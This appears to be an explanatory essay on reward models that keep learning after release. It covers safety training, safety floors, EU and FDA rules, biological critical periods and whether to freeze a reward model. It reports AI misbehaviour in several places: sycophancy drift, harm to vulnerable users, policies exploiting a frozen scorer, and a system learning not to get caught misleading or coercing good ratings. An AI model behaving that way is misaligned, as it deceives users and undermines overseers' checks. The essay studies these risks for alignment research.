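Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, works best after a sudden failure, because after a slow decline the previous version has nearly the same fault. In the earlier example, going back from release 50 to release 49 would raise the refusal rate only from 73.9% to 74.3%. The developer needs a version from before the decline, and restoring it discards anything useful the model has learned since. OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-4o and restored a version that was also sycophantic. The developer must also remove or relabel the feedback that caused the problem, or the next round of training may bring it back.

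### A little safety training every day

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a developer could give the system a little character training, which reinforces its intended values and habits, before each day's release. Safety training would then again be the system's most recent training, at least until the next conversation.

Whether a small dose is enough depends on how fast the system is changing. Suppose that each day's learning from users removes 0.5% of the current refusal rate, and that character training then closes a fraction c of the gap between the new rate and 95%. The rate after training settles at

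95% × c / (1 − 0.995(1 − c)).

If the training closes 1% of the gap each day, the refusal rate still falls to 64%. The rate settles at 87% if the training closes 5%, and at 93% if it closes 20%. Daily training can therefore stop a decline without fully reversing it. To choose the right amount of training, developers would have to measure both how fast the refusal rate declines and how fast training restores it.

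Daily character training also works only for behavior it covers. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, added safety examples improved scores on public tests but barely reduced the harm. Character training could have the same effect if its examples resemble the tests more than they resemble the conversations in which the model is changing.

Fast updates can also fix safety problems. If a system behaves badly in an unfamiliar situation, its developer can retrain it quickly, while a frozen model keeps the fault until the next release. The essay counts this as a possible benefit but says it is unclear whether methods that teach new skills well will correct values equally well.

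### Forecasting where a system will go

Evaluators can't feasibly test a general-purpose system after every update if it adapts separately to each user. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead propose testing how such a system might change. Evaluators would run many copies in a sandbox, a controlled environment where simulated users talk to them over many sessions. At regular intervals, they would pause the learning and measure each copy's abilities and tendencies. They could use the records to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change, based on its current state and the conversations it is likely to have next.

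The experiments by Williams and colleagues worked somewhat like such a sandbox, and their results depended heavily on which users were simulated. Without the vulnerable 2% of users, the experiments would not have revealed the harmful behavior.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that might be fundamental:

- **Sensitivity to small differences.** As with the weather, tiny differences between two systems may grow until prediction is impossible. A forecasting error of 0.1 percentage points that doubled with every release would exceed 10 points after seven releases.
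- **Several possible end points.** A system may settle into one of several stable patterns of behavior depending on its early experience. A single bad run proves that a bad pattern exists, but no number of good runs can rule one out. If one history in 1,000 leads to a bad pattern, 300 sandbox runs have a 74% chance of missing it.

One proposal is to design systems that are easier to predict. A developer could choose update rules that make systems with different histories behave increasingly alike. The developer could also stop a system from learning beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, or use a circuit breaker that pauses or reverses learning when a monitor's forecasts become uncertain. The proposal is mostly a research agenda. Its one example of a working predictor covers changes within a single conversation, where the model's weights stay fixed.

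### Fixing one part and adapting another

A developer can freeze part of the reward and update the rest, for example by keeping a set of written principles fixed while retraining the scorer that applies them. User feedback then can't change the principles, so a rule against flattery stays in place even if users start to reward it. An outside reviewer can also read the principles and compare them with the scorer's decisions.

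A scorer's interpretation of a written principle can change even when its wording doesn't. For example, after enough feedback from users who dislike correction, "be respectful" could come to mean "never disagree". To catch this, the developer can keep a set of cases that people have judged and test every new scorer on them. People need to add cases as new situations arise, and someone has to be able to change the principles if they turn out to be wrong.

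Another option is to keep a fixed safety score and maximize user satisfaction only while the average score stays above a floor:

maximize E[u] − λ KL(policy, reference), subject to E[s] ≥ floor,

where u is predicted satisfaction, which keeps updating, and s is the fixed safety score. In practice, training can use the reward u + μs and adjust the weight μ along the way, raising it when average safety falls below the floor and lowering it when there is room to spare.

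A floor on the average safety score gives more protection than a fixed safety weight. Suppose a cautious answer scores 5 for satisfaction and 1 for safety, while a risky answer scores 8 and 0. If safety has a fixed weight of 4, the cautious answer wins by 9 to 8. But if new feedback raises the risky answer's satisfaction score to 35, the risky answer wins by 35 to 9. With a safety floor of 0.95, the policy can give the risky answer at most 5% of the time, however much users like it. Meta's experiment with heart reactions used fixed weights, and safety violations rose in both new versions. A floor based on measured violations could have ruled out both versions.

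The floor has several weaknesses, however:

- **It allows a decline.** A policy that starts at 0.99 can fall to 0.95 if users prefer the riskier answers.
- **An average can hide concentrated harm.** If a system always harms the most vulnerable 2% of users and treats everyone else safely, its average safety score is 0.98, well above the floor. Separate floors for different groups would help, but only if the developer can identify the groups.
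- **The safety score is itself a frozen scorer.** Training will favor answers that please users and that the score wrongly rates as safe. People therefore have to keep checking new answers, and may eventually have to update the part that was supposed to stay fixed.

Engineers have used similar methods in simpler settings. Shielding blocks actions that a formal model marks as unsafe, and constrained decision problems limit the expected penalty for an agent's behavior. Pacchiardi and colleagues caution that such methods are harder to apply to general-purpose models. A robot's engineers can define a collision precisely, but whether advice is harmful may depend on who asked for it and what they do next.

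The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests dividing the network into a stable part that holds safe behavior and a flexible part that learns. Today's models aren't divided this way, since the same weights hold both skills and safety training. Even if they were, the flexible part might learn to bypass the stable one.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets specific rules for "high-risk" systems that keep learning after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. For example, a hiring tool can create a feedback loop by learning from decisions it helped to make.

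Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act also relies on monitoring after release, which Recital 155 describes as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn.

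Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't cover Article 43, but that article is used to assess compliance with the postponed requirements, so it has little practical effect until they apply.

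Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030. It is unclear whether months of small weight updates would count as such a change. An ordinary chat assistant also doesn't become high-risk just because it learns from its users, so the rule on feedback loops may not cover a case like GPT-4o's.

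The US Food and Drug Administration uses a similar approach for medical devices. It long approved only "locked" algorithms and required a separate review for later changes. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can now get future changes approved as part of its original application. The FDA first finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer doesn't have to submit a new marketing application for changes authorized this way (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024),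 but it must carry them out exactly as planned (the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2025).

A plan for updating a reward model could specify the sources of feedback, the tests for each version, the largest acceptable change from a fixed baseline and the conditions for a rollback. Such a plan is easier to write for software that reads medical scans, where doctors can eventually establish the right answer, than for an assistant that learns from approval. The assistant's developer can specify the update procedure in advance but can't list everything users might teach the assistant.

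Under the AI Act and California's SB 53, whether a general-purpose model needs extra oversight depends partly on how much computing power was used to train it. Wilf-Townsend points out that this becomes a less reliable measure of a model's abilities if the model keeps learning while in use. Regulators could instead monitor each copy as it learns, but that might require access to private conversations.

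## Which biological calibrations lock in early, and which stay open?

The visual cortex's balance between input from the two eyes mostly locks in early in life. The drives behind sex, fighting and parenting stay open much longer, at least in male mice, where half an hour of adult experience can have a lasting effect. The stress response falls in between, because early care shapes it and puberty can reshape it.

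Biologists distinguish critical periods, when experience sets a trait that later experience can hardly change, from sensitive periods, when experience has a larger effect than at other times but the trait can still change afterward. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, give language as an example of both. People can learn a new language well into adulthood, but those who never hear certain speech sounds early in life permanently lose the ability to tell them apart.

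### Closing one eye

In the early 1960s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens and later recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. After at least a month of closure, more than 98% of the neurons did not respond to the eye that had been closed, according to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*. The kittens saw very poorly with that eye after it was reopened. The same procedure had far less effect on an adult cat, as *Against cortical reorganisation* recounts.

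A neuron's ocular dominance is the relative strength of the two eyes in driving it, and it can shift quickly in a young animal. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* cites a study in which two and a half days of eye closure sharply reduced the share of neurons that responded to both eyes. Children have a similar window. Abnormal input to one eye in infancy causes amblyopia, a permanent loss of visual sharpness, unless the problem is corrected during childhood. *Autism: A "Critical Period" Disorder?* describes this as the observation that inspired the animal experiments.

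Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the kittens' two eyes compete for neurons, because disuse alone could not explain the loss. When they closed both eyes from birth, more than half of the neurons still responded to both eyes. When they covered the eyes in turn, so that each got plenty of use but never at the same time, nearly every neuron ended up responding to only one eye.

Later work in mice suggests the competition is lopsided. When the eyes first open, each half of the visual cortex responds almost only to the eye on the opposite side of the head. Gorzek and Trachtenberg report that closing this eye weakens the cortex's response to it by the same amount whether the other eye is open or closed. Responses to the eye on the same side develop later and depend on what both eyes see.

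### What opens the window?

The standard explanation for the timing of critical periods is inhibition, the signals neurons use to quiet one another. The main inhibitory chemical in the cortex is GABA. *Brain Plasticity and Disease* describes mice that lack one of the enzymes for making it. Closing one eye doesn't shift ocular dominance in these mice, but diazepam, which strengthens GABA's effect, restores the shift. In mice whose inhibition matures early, the critical period also comes early. *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult* points out that two animals of the same age can therefore be at different stages, one before its critical period and the other past it.

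Gorzek and Trachtenberg dispute this account. Recordings from mice show the same balance of excitation and inhibition when the eyes open as in the classic critical period, so a late change in that balance can't be what opens it. After one eye closes, the first change in the cortex is a temporary loss of inhibition, which lets other connections reorganize. They therefore think inhibition mainly makes changes permanent rather than starting them. They also note that mice given diazepam early don't develop normal binocular neurons, so the drug does more than turn plasticity on.

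They go further and argue that the critical period has no distinct opening, because vision shapes the cortex from the moment the eyes open. Earlier researchers saw no shift in ocular dominance when they closed one eye during the first week. But if the closed eye is on the opposite side from the cortex being measured, the cortex's responses to that eye keep maturing almost normally, while responses to the open eye develop poorly even though that eye sees well. The usual measure, which compares responses to the two eyes, misses this damage because the result is about the same as in any young animal. On this view, a critical period differs from the rest of development only in that it ends.

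A transplant experiment fits both accounts. When researchers moved immature inhibitory neurons into the visual cortex of adult mice, a new period of plasticity began about 34 days later, once the cells reached the age at which native ones supposedly start the original period. Supporters of the standard account take this as evidence that maturing inhibition triggers plasticity. Gorzek and Trachtenberg reply that the new cells probably lose their input easily when an eye closes, which would again cause a temporary loss of inhibition.

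### What closes it, and how can it reopen?

As the critical period ends, a mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net forms around some neurons, especially a type of inhibitory cell. In a 2002 *Science* paper, Pizzorusso, Medini, Berardi and colleagues tested whether these nets keep the critical period from reopening. Raising rats in the dark delayed the nets' formation. The team then used the enzyme chondroitinase ABC to break down a main component of the nets in adult rats, and closed one of each rat's eyes. Ocular dominance shifted toward the open eye, which doesn't normally happen at that age.

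*Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* describes the effect as real but modest. *Chondroitinase and Antidepressants Promote Plasticity by Releasing TRKB from Dephosphorylating Control* repeated the test in four-month-old mice, with one eye closed for seven days. The enzyme restored plasticity in ordinary mice, but not in mice whose net-covered inhibitory neurons had only one working copy of the gene for TrkB, a receptor that helps connections change. Removing the nets therefore seems to permit a change that other molecules have to carry out.

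The nets are one of several "brakes" on plasticity. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* also lists the Nogo receptor, the protein PirB, and Lynx1, which acts on the balance between excitation and inhibition. Lifting these brakes can restore plasticity in adults, as can a stay in the dark, the antidepressant fluoxetine, a more stimulating cage, or drugs that block GABA. Blocking GABA can have this effect even though strengthening GABA makes the window open earlier in young animals. One explanation is that inhibition opens the window when it reaches a certain level, then closes it by continuing to grow.

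The adult brain therefore actively maintains closure, but the closure is incomplete. Gorzek and Trachtenberg suggest that permanence applies mainly to the connections that carry signals into the cortex from the thalamus, which relays input from the eyes. Experience gradually removes a type of receptor that these connections need in order to change. Connections within the cortex stay plastic, so an animal can keep learning about what it sees while the basic processing stays stable.

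In these reopening experiments, a shift toward the open eye shows that adult connections can change, but not that the animal sees any better. Ocular dominance is a poor guide to useful vision. Gorzek and Trachtenberg note that a neuron apparently driven by one eye alone can still respond normally to the depth cues that come from differences between the two eyes' images.

### Imprinting in birds

Innate drives and attachments are closer to a reward function than vision is, because they affect what an animal seeks and avoids. Many of them involve the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, thirst, stress hormones, sex, aggression and parental care. It largely sets the bodily states an animal acts to maintain.

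Filial imprinting is the classic example of early attachment. A newly hatched chick or gosling follows the first conspicuous moving thing it meets and soon prefers it to anything else. This is normally its mother, but the zoologist Konrad Lorenz got goslings to follow him. Imprinting can happen only during a period of a few days.

In 2012, Shinji Yamaguchi and colleagues reported that thyroid hormone flows into a chick's brain during imprinting and starts the sensitive period. When they gave the hormone to chicks that had missed this period, the chicks could still imprint. This doesn't show that the hormone can change an established attachment, since these chicks had none to replace.

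### Growing up together

Most people feel a strong aversion to sex with their siblings. In 1891, the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that this aversion develops between children who live together, whether or not they are related. The best-known support comes from Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children grew up in small peer groups and rarely married one another.

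The sociologist Joseph Shepher used the kibbutz data to argue that the aversion forms between birth and age six. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* shows how little evidence this rests on. Of the 14 couples who married within their peer group, eight had joined the same group only after age six. But 12 had been together only after age three, so the same reasoning would support a window from birth to three. Marriage is also an indirect measure of attraction, because people have many other reasons to marry or not. And children who meet earlier usually spend more years together, so the records can't easily separate an early window from a slow effect of time.

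Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, studied people with actual siblings. Across several tests with more than 600 participants, they asked about family history, help given to each sibling, disgust at the idea of sex with a sibling, and moral disapproval of incest between other people. They expected two cues to matter:

- **Seeing one's mother care for the sibling as a newborn.** This is strong evidence of kinship, but only an older child can have it.
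- **Years of living together before adulthood.** This is weaker evidence, but it's available to younger siblings too.

Both predictions held up. Among people who lacked the first cue, including all younger siblings thinking about older ones, more years together went with more help, more disgust and stronger disapproval. Among older siblings who had seen their mother with the newborn, the number of years made no difference.

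Among older siblings, seeing the newborn largely displaced years together as a predictor of helping. Seeing the newborn had a correlation of 0.32 with helping, and this fell only to 0.22 after the researchers controlled for years together. The correlation between years together and helping fell from 0.24 to 0.04 after they controlled for seeing the newborn. Conscious beliefs mattered less, since years together predicted aversion even toward siblings whom participants knew to be adopted or stepsiblings.

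Lieberman and colleagues found no sign of an early window for the second cue, time spent living together. Total time together predicted people's responses better than the age at which it began, and the researchers expected the cue to count until late adolescence. They suggest earlier researchers may have mistaken the effect of the newborn cue for an early window, because a child who sees a sibling as a newborn has also lived with that sibling from the start. This explanation fits families better than kibbutz peers, who had different mothers.

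The evidence is correlational, and some samples were small, with only 30 people in the analysis of moral disapproval among older siblings. Lieberman and colleagues found that disapproval of incest tracked years spent with an opposite-sex sibling but not a same-sex one, which supports their theory because only opposite-sex siblings risk inbreeding. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found the reverse, though its sample was small and its questions were about imagined situations. Childhood experience probably does shape this aversion, but no one has established whether or when the window closes.

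### Early care, puberty and stress

When something stressful happens, the hypothalamus sends a hormone to the pituitary gland, which signals the adrenal glands to release cortisol. Blood cortisol peaks after roughly 20 to 25 minutes. Severe early neglect can blunt this response, so cortisol rises less than usual. Science News' *Puberty can repair the brain's stress responses after hardship early in life* describes how psychologist Megan Gunnar collected saliva from two- and three-year-olds in an orphanage and was surprised to find less cortisol than in the average toddler.

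Filetti, Kane-Grade and Gunnar (2023), in *The Development of Stress Reactivity and Regulation in Children and Adolescents*, conclude that the stress-response system has two main calibration periods, one before birth and in infancy and the other around puberty. Orphanage children who moved to families before about age two later responded to stress much like children raised in families from birth, while those who moved after that age had blunted responses.

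In a Romanian trial, researchers randomly assigned children in institutions to foster families or usual care, which makes it more likely that care is the cause. At about age 13, the children left in institutions had blunted stress responses. Foster care improved the cortisol response only in children placed before 24 months. Age at placement was not randomized, so the trial is better evidence that care matters than that the window ends at exactly 24 months.

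Gunnar's team followed adopted children for several years and reported in 2019 that early blunting of the cortisol response faded within individual children as puberty advanced. The blunting had looked permanent because it lasted for years after children moved to good homes. Stress reactivity normally rises at puberty, so these children need to be compared with others their age to tell whether they have recovered.

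It's uncertain how widely this result applies and whether puberty causes it. *Assessing the stability of psychobiological stress reactivity during adolescence* notes that the evidence comes mainly from children who had lived in institutions. *Long-Term Effects of Adverse Maternal Care on Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal (HPA) Axis Function* followed rhesus macaques whose mothers had mistreated them in infancy. The young macaques' stress systems were abnormal during their first year, but the effects disappeared before puberty, so time or a better environment may sometimes be enough for recovery without puberty.

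*Recalibration of the stress response system over adult development* describes a theory that the system adjusts to the conditions it meets at puberty and can become more or less reactive. A child who moved from a safe home to a dangerous one could in principle change for the worse. The paper also discusses whether pregnancy and childbirth open another window for recalibration in adults.

### How adult experience changes sex and aggression in mice

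Mice can mate and fight without training, and biologists long assumed that fixed circuits in the hypothalamus controlled both. To test this, Remedios, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) used tiny microscopes implanted in the brains of adult male mice to record 175 to 300 neurons per mouse each day in a part of the hypothalamus that controls both behaviors (*Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex*).

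In male mice without social or sexual experience, male and female visitors activated overlapping groups of neurons. Each mouse then met five males and five females a day. By the third day, the two activity patterns were almost uncorrelated in five of the seven mice. The other two never developed separate patterns, and they never mounted or attacked another mouse.

Smell alone didn't separate the patterns, which stayed similar in three mice that could sniff the visitors but not mount or attack them. Spending 30 minutes with a female separated the patterns by the next day in both mice tested, while two mice that spent the time with a male showed no change. In a related test without brain recording, all four males that had spent 30 minutes with a female attacked a male visitor the next day, and none of eight inexperienced males did. If the experience made no difference, a difference this large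 would happen by chance about once in 500 times.

The separate patterns then lasted for months in mice that lived alone, so this calibration happens late but seems to hold. Remedios and colleagues didn't test whether different experience could undo it.

Fighting changes the same group of neurons. Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues (2020) put a smaller, submissive male into each mouse's cage once a day for five days (*Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP*). Most of the 138 resident mice became more aggressive, with the increase leveling off by the fourth day. Aggression was still higher three months later, the longest period tested. After a month, however, the mice still fought for longer than on the first day but were no longer clearly quicker to attack.

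Winning fights strengthened a connection to these neurons from the amygdalohippocampal area, a neighboring region. To test whether this caused the aggression, the team made the cells sensitive to light and used light pulses to change the connection. Strengthening it over three days made mice more aggressive even though they had never fought. Weakening it after each fight largely prevented the usual increase in aggression. *Potentiation of divergent medial amygdala pathways* (2020) found that attacking also strengthens other connections into the hypothalamus, and that weakening them blocks the rise in aggression that follows traumatic stress.

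About 23% of the mice never became aggressive, although all the mice were genetically almost identical. The peaceful mice had slightly less testosterone before the first fight, and the gap widened because levels rose only in the mice that fought. When Stagkourakis and colleagues gave the peaceful mice testosterone implants, all of them began to attack, and the connection became able to strengthen. The implants raised testosterone to more than twice the average of the trained fighters, so the test shows that the hormone can enable this plasticity but doesn't show that natural differences explain all the variation. Adult mice kept in the same conditions can therefore differ in whether this connection is still able to change.

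### From killing pups to caring for them

Male mice that have never mated often attack or kill pups. About two weeks after mating, they stop and begin to care for pups, and they continue while the young grow up, according to *Mating-induced prolactin surge is not required for subsequent neurogenesis in male mice*. No one knows what causes the delay. It is useful because mouse pregnancies last about three weeks, so the father is ready shortly before his own pups arrive. Living with the pregnant female seems to be part of what triggers the change (*Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons*).

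Fatherhood seems to suppress the circuit for infanticide without removing it. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* describes experiments on neurons that run from the amygdalohippocampal area to the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus central to parental care. When researchers activated these neurons, fathers became more likely to attack pups again. Cells that release the hormone oxytocin normally inhibit this pathway. Miyamichi (2024), in *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, also gives oxytocin a central role in the change in behavior, along with estrogen.

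Other settings in the hypothalamus change reversibly throughout life. Connections change during pregnancy, breastfeeding and dehydration, and feeding circuits switch between hunger and fullness, as *RNA-sequencing Reveals Altered Gene Expression in the Ventromedial Hypothalamus* describes.

### No single rule of early closure

Biological calibrations do not all close early, even for the drives that determine what an animal wants, and a setting that forms early is not necessarily permanent. The stress response takes shape in infancy and can change a decade later, while a male mouse's separate responses to males and females form in adulthood and then last for months.

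| Calibration | What sets it | Window | Can it reopen or change back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocular dominance (cats, rodents) | What each eye sees | Early life | Partly, if researchers remove the nets or other brakes |
| Filial imprinting (chicks) | A conspicuous moving object | First few days after hatching | Thyroid hormone reopens it for chicks that missed it |
| Aversion to siblings (people) | Seeing one's mother with the newborn, or years of living together | Childhood, perhaps until late adolescence | Unknown |
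| Stress response (people) | Quality of care | Before birth and in infancy, then again around puberty | Yes, at least in some children adopted from institutions |
| Separate responses to males and females (male mice) | Sexual experience | Still open in adults | Lasts for months; no one has tested reversal |
| Aggression (male mice) | Winning fights | Still open in adults with enough testosterone | Lasts at least three months; weakening one connection blocks the increase |
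| Care for pups (male mice) | Mating and living with a pregnant female | Adulthood, about two weeks after mating | Activating one pathway brings back attacks on pups |
| Hunger (rodents) | Food and energy reserves | Lifelong | Changes back and forth all the time |

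## Should a reward model have a critical period?

A critical period could help if early feedback is more accurate than later feedback and people's preferences change slowly. Evolutionary models tend to favor ending the period of learning in stable environments but not in changing ones. But a critical period would preserve any mistakes in the early feedback, and experiments on artificial networks show that poor early training can do lasting damage.

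Under this proposal, labelers supervised by the developer would compare the current policy's answers, and the reward model would train on their choices over several rounds. The developer would then freeze the reward model so that later clicks from users no longer changed its scores. The proposal adds to ordinary freezing the rule that a reward model should train on feedback only while someone can check it.

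### Closing off an AI's desires

The closest published argument seems to be *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025). He writes about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns roughly as he thinks the brain does. It would have a fixed reward function, comparable to the innate wiring that makes pain bad and food good, and two learning algorithms. One learns how the world works, and the other adjusts the system's desires until they predict reward. For example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only a person's knowledge, while enjoying a new activity creates a desire to do it again.

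The danger is that the second algorithm will work too well. If the reward depends on human feedback, the system's desires will come to reflect every flaw in how that feedback is measured, and a capable system might force people to give it good ratings. One response is to turn off the second algorithm after a set time and leave the first running. In RLHF, human feedback corresponds to the built-in reward and the reward model to the learned desires, so this would mean updating the reward model only during a critical period. Byrnes doesn't draw this parallel, and he treats the KL penalty in RLHF as a separate topic.

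Byrnes also rejects the simple version as "too crude". Stopping early prevents ordinary overfitting because a model usually learns the broad pattern in its data before the noise. But "don't mislead people" isn't obviously simpler than "don't get caught misleading people". He expects a system to learn the second rule first, because people only get annoyed when they notice they've been misled, so stopping early would lock in the wrong rule.

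Byrnes is more hopeful about pausing updates selectively, which he suggests is how human compassion works. In his account, part of the brain learns to recognize other people when they are physically present. When they are absent, it stops updating but still responds to the thought of them, so people don't gradually learn that it is fine to harm someone far away who can't retaliate. A comparable rule for a reward model would accept labels only from people who were able to check the answer, no matter when they labeled it.

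Closing off desires also creates problems. The system's final desires depend on what it happened to learn first. More seriously, a desire for something like "human flourishing" rests on a vague concept that can shift as the system learns more about the world. The closed system can't consult its own reactions again when it meets a strange new case, as a person can. A reader of the essay objected that Claude models already reason sensibly about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions picked up in training. In reply to a similar objection, Byrnes says that even science-fiction cases are familiar to a language model because the internet is full of them. He offers no solution, and he has grown more pessimistic about his own 2023 plan to implant a good desire and then limit further changes.

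### When should an animal stop learning?

Biologists have studied a similar question with mathematical models. They calculate which strategy would leave the most offspring, then check whether experience matters more at some ages than at others, rather than assuming a critical period.

In a 2016 model by Karthik Panchanathan and Willem Frankenhuis, an animal is born into one of two unchanging environments, such as a safe one or a dangerous one. In each period, it receives an imperfect cue to its environment and can develop one step toward a body suited to either. *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2021) explains that such models usually favor learning early, because the animal becomes more certain as cues accumulate. An animal that specializes late also has time for fewer steps. *Adaptive explanations for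 sensitive windows in development* describes an older version in which the animal had to choose in each period between sampling a cue and building its body.

A small calculation shows why a changing environment gives a different answer. Suppose safety and danger are equally likely at first, and each cue is right 75% of the time. An animal receives five "safe" cues and then two "danger" cues. The table shows the probability that the environment is currently safe.

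| Cues so far | Environment never changes | 10% chance of a switch each period |
|---|---|---|
| Five "safe" | 99.6% | 94.5% |
| Then one "danger" | 98.8% | 66% |
| Then a second "danger" | 96.4% | 36% |

The animal loses little by ignoring the late cues in the stable environment, but in the changing one, two late cues are enough to reverse the conclusion.

Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2022), in *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment*, worked out the best strategies when the environment can switch during development. They simulated pairs of identical animals, separated them at different ages, then gave them opposite cues and measured how different they were at maturity. Whenever learning from cues was beneficial, some plasticity remained until the end of development. If the environment changed often, late cues had the largest effect because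 they best predicted the conditions the animal would face as an adult.

Adults in the model can't change, so the result shows only that an animal shouldn't stop learning before it has to, not that it should keep learning for life. In some cases, the animal also did best by ignoring cues altogether and preparing for the more common environment rather than the latest one. This happened, for example, when adulthood lasted 20 periods, twice as long as development. By the same logic, a reward model that will stay frozen for a long time should reflect lasting preferences more than recent labels.

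A developer also needs a reason to stop updating a reward model. Frankenhuis, Nettle and Dall (2019), in *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects*, point out that if the environment might change or the cues might be wrong, committing early is at best neutral unless staying flexible has a drawback. For animals, the drawback may be the energy or time it takes, or a period of poor fit while switching. A developer who keeps updating a reward model has to pay for labels and tests, but the main drawback may be that later feedback is worse.

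The 2021 model by Walasek and colleagues is closer to this situation because the environment is stable but the reliability of the cues changes with age. When reliability fell steadily from 95% to 55%, sensitive periods evolved only early in development. They evolved later in development only if reliability rose at some point. The case of falling reliability resembles a developer who starts with careful labelers and later has only thumbs-up clicks. However, the late cues in the model are only noisy, whereas user approval can be wrong in the same direction every time.

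The models also suggest that a window should close when the animal has learned enough, rather than at a fixed age. *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* (Frankenhuis and Walasek, 2019) cites zebra finches, which can learn a song for longer if they have no adult to learn from, and rat pups, whose hearing specializes later if they grow up with constant white noise. A developer could likewise freeze a reward model when new labels stop improving its accuracy, instead of choosing a date in advance.

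Direct evidence for these theories is limited. In one experiment, fruit flies evolved the ability to learn where to lay eggs when the best site changed predictably between generations, but not when the site was stable and the cues were unreliable. The flies had only one chance to learn, so the experiment didn't test when a sensitive period should end. *The evolution of sensitive periods beyond early ontogeny*, by Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis, reports that no one seems to have made sensitive periods evolve in an experiment.

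### Weighing drift against bias

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates how long a frozen reward model could outperform one that keeps learning from worse feedback.

Suppose that the correct score for an answer drifts at random, with variance Q per step. At each step, feedback gives the correct score plus random noise with variance 1. The best method moves its estimate a certain fraction of the way toward each new observation. In the long run, that fraction, or learning rate, is

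(√(Q² + 4Q) − Q) / 2.

At Q = 0.01, the learning rate is about 0.095, so each observation moves the estimate a little less than a tenth of the way toward the observed value. If the correct score never drifts, the best estimate is the average of all the observations. The learning rate after n observations is then 1/n, which falls toward zero without anyone choosing when to stop.

Now suppose the early feedback was unbiased but all later feedback is too high by b. A reward model that keeps updating will eventually absorb the whole bias, which adds b² to its average squared error. A frozen one avoids the bias, but drift adds Q to its error at every step. The frozen model therefore has the smaller error for about

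b² / Q steps.

With b = 1 and Q = 0.01, that is 100 steps. The table gives the average squared error of each, assuming both start at the long-run value of 0.095.

| Steps since closure | Frozen | Still updating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 200 | 2.10 | 1.10 |

Doubling the bias quadruples the period to 400 steps. Halving the bias should in theory shorten the period to 25 steps, but the updating model picks up the bias so slowly that the frozen model does better only from about step 11 to step 15, and by a trivial amount. So freezing is worthwhile only if later feedback is considerably worse, and a developer who could measure the bias might subtract it instead.

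The calculation leaves out two effects. The policy may learn to exploit the frozen scorer's errors, which would shorten the period. The bias may also grow, for example if users who dislike flattery leave, and this would lengthen the period. To estimate Q and b, a developer could ask trusted labelers to judge the same answers again every few months and compare their choices with users' choices.

### Critical periods in artificial networks

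Artificial networks can have critical periods that nobody designed. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained an image classifier on pictures blurred to imitate cataracts. After a varying number of epochs (passes through the training data), they switched to sharp pictures and trained for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times the normal rate. Forty epochs of blur did the most damage during the early phase of rapid learning, and little or none later.

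The type of early error also mattered. Networks that started with upside-down pictures or shuffled labels recovered quickly once they were trained on correct data. Replacing the pictures with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blurring them did. A network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but it learns from blurred pictures not to expect fine detail.

A change in people's preferences is more like shuffled labels than like blur, because the answers stay the same while their ratings change. If reward models behave like these classifiers, a reward model could still learn to reward flattery long after its natural critical period, and developers would have to stop the updates to prevent this. Vague early labels might do more lasting damage by leaving the reward model unable to recognize fine distinctions between answers. It isn't clear how far this applies, because a reward model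 usually starts as a language model that has already learned a great deal from text.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found a possible explanation in a much simpler kind of network. It had two parallel pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs were added together. A pathway learned faster if its own connections were already strong and if the remaining error was large. That error was

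target − (output of A + output of B).

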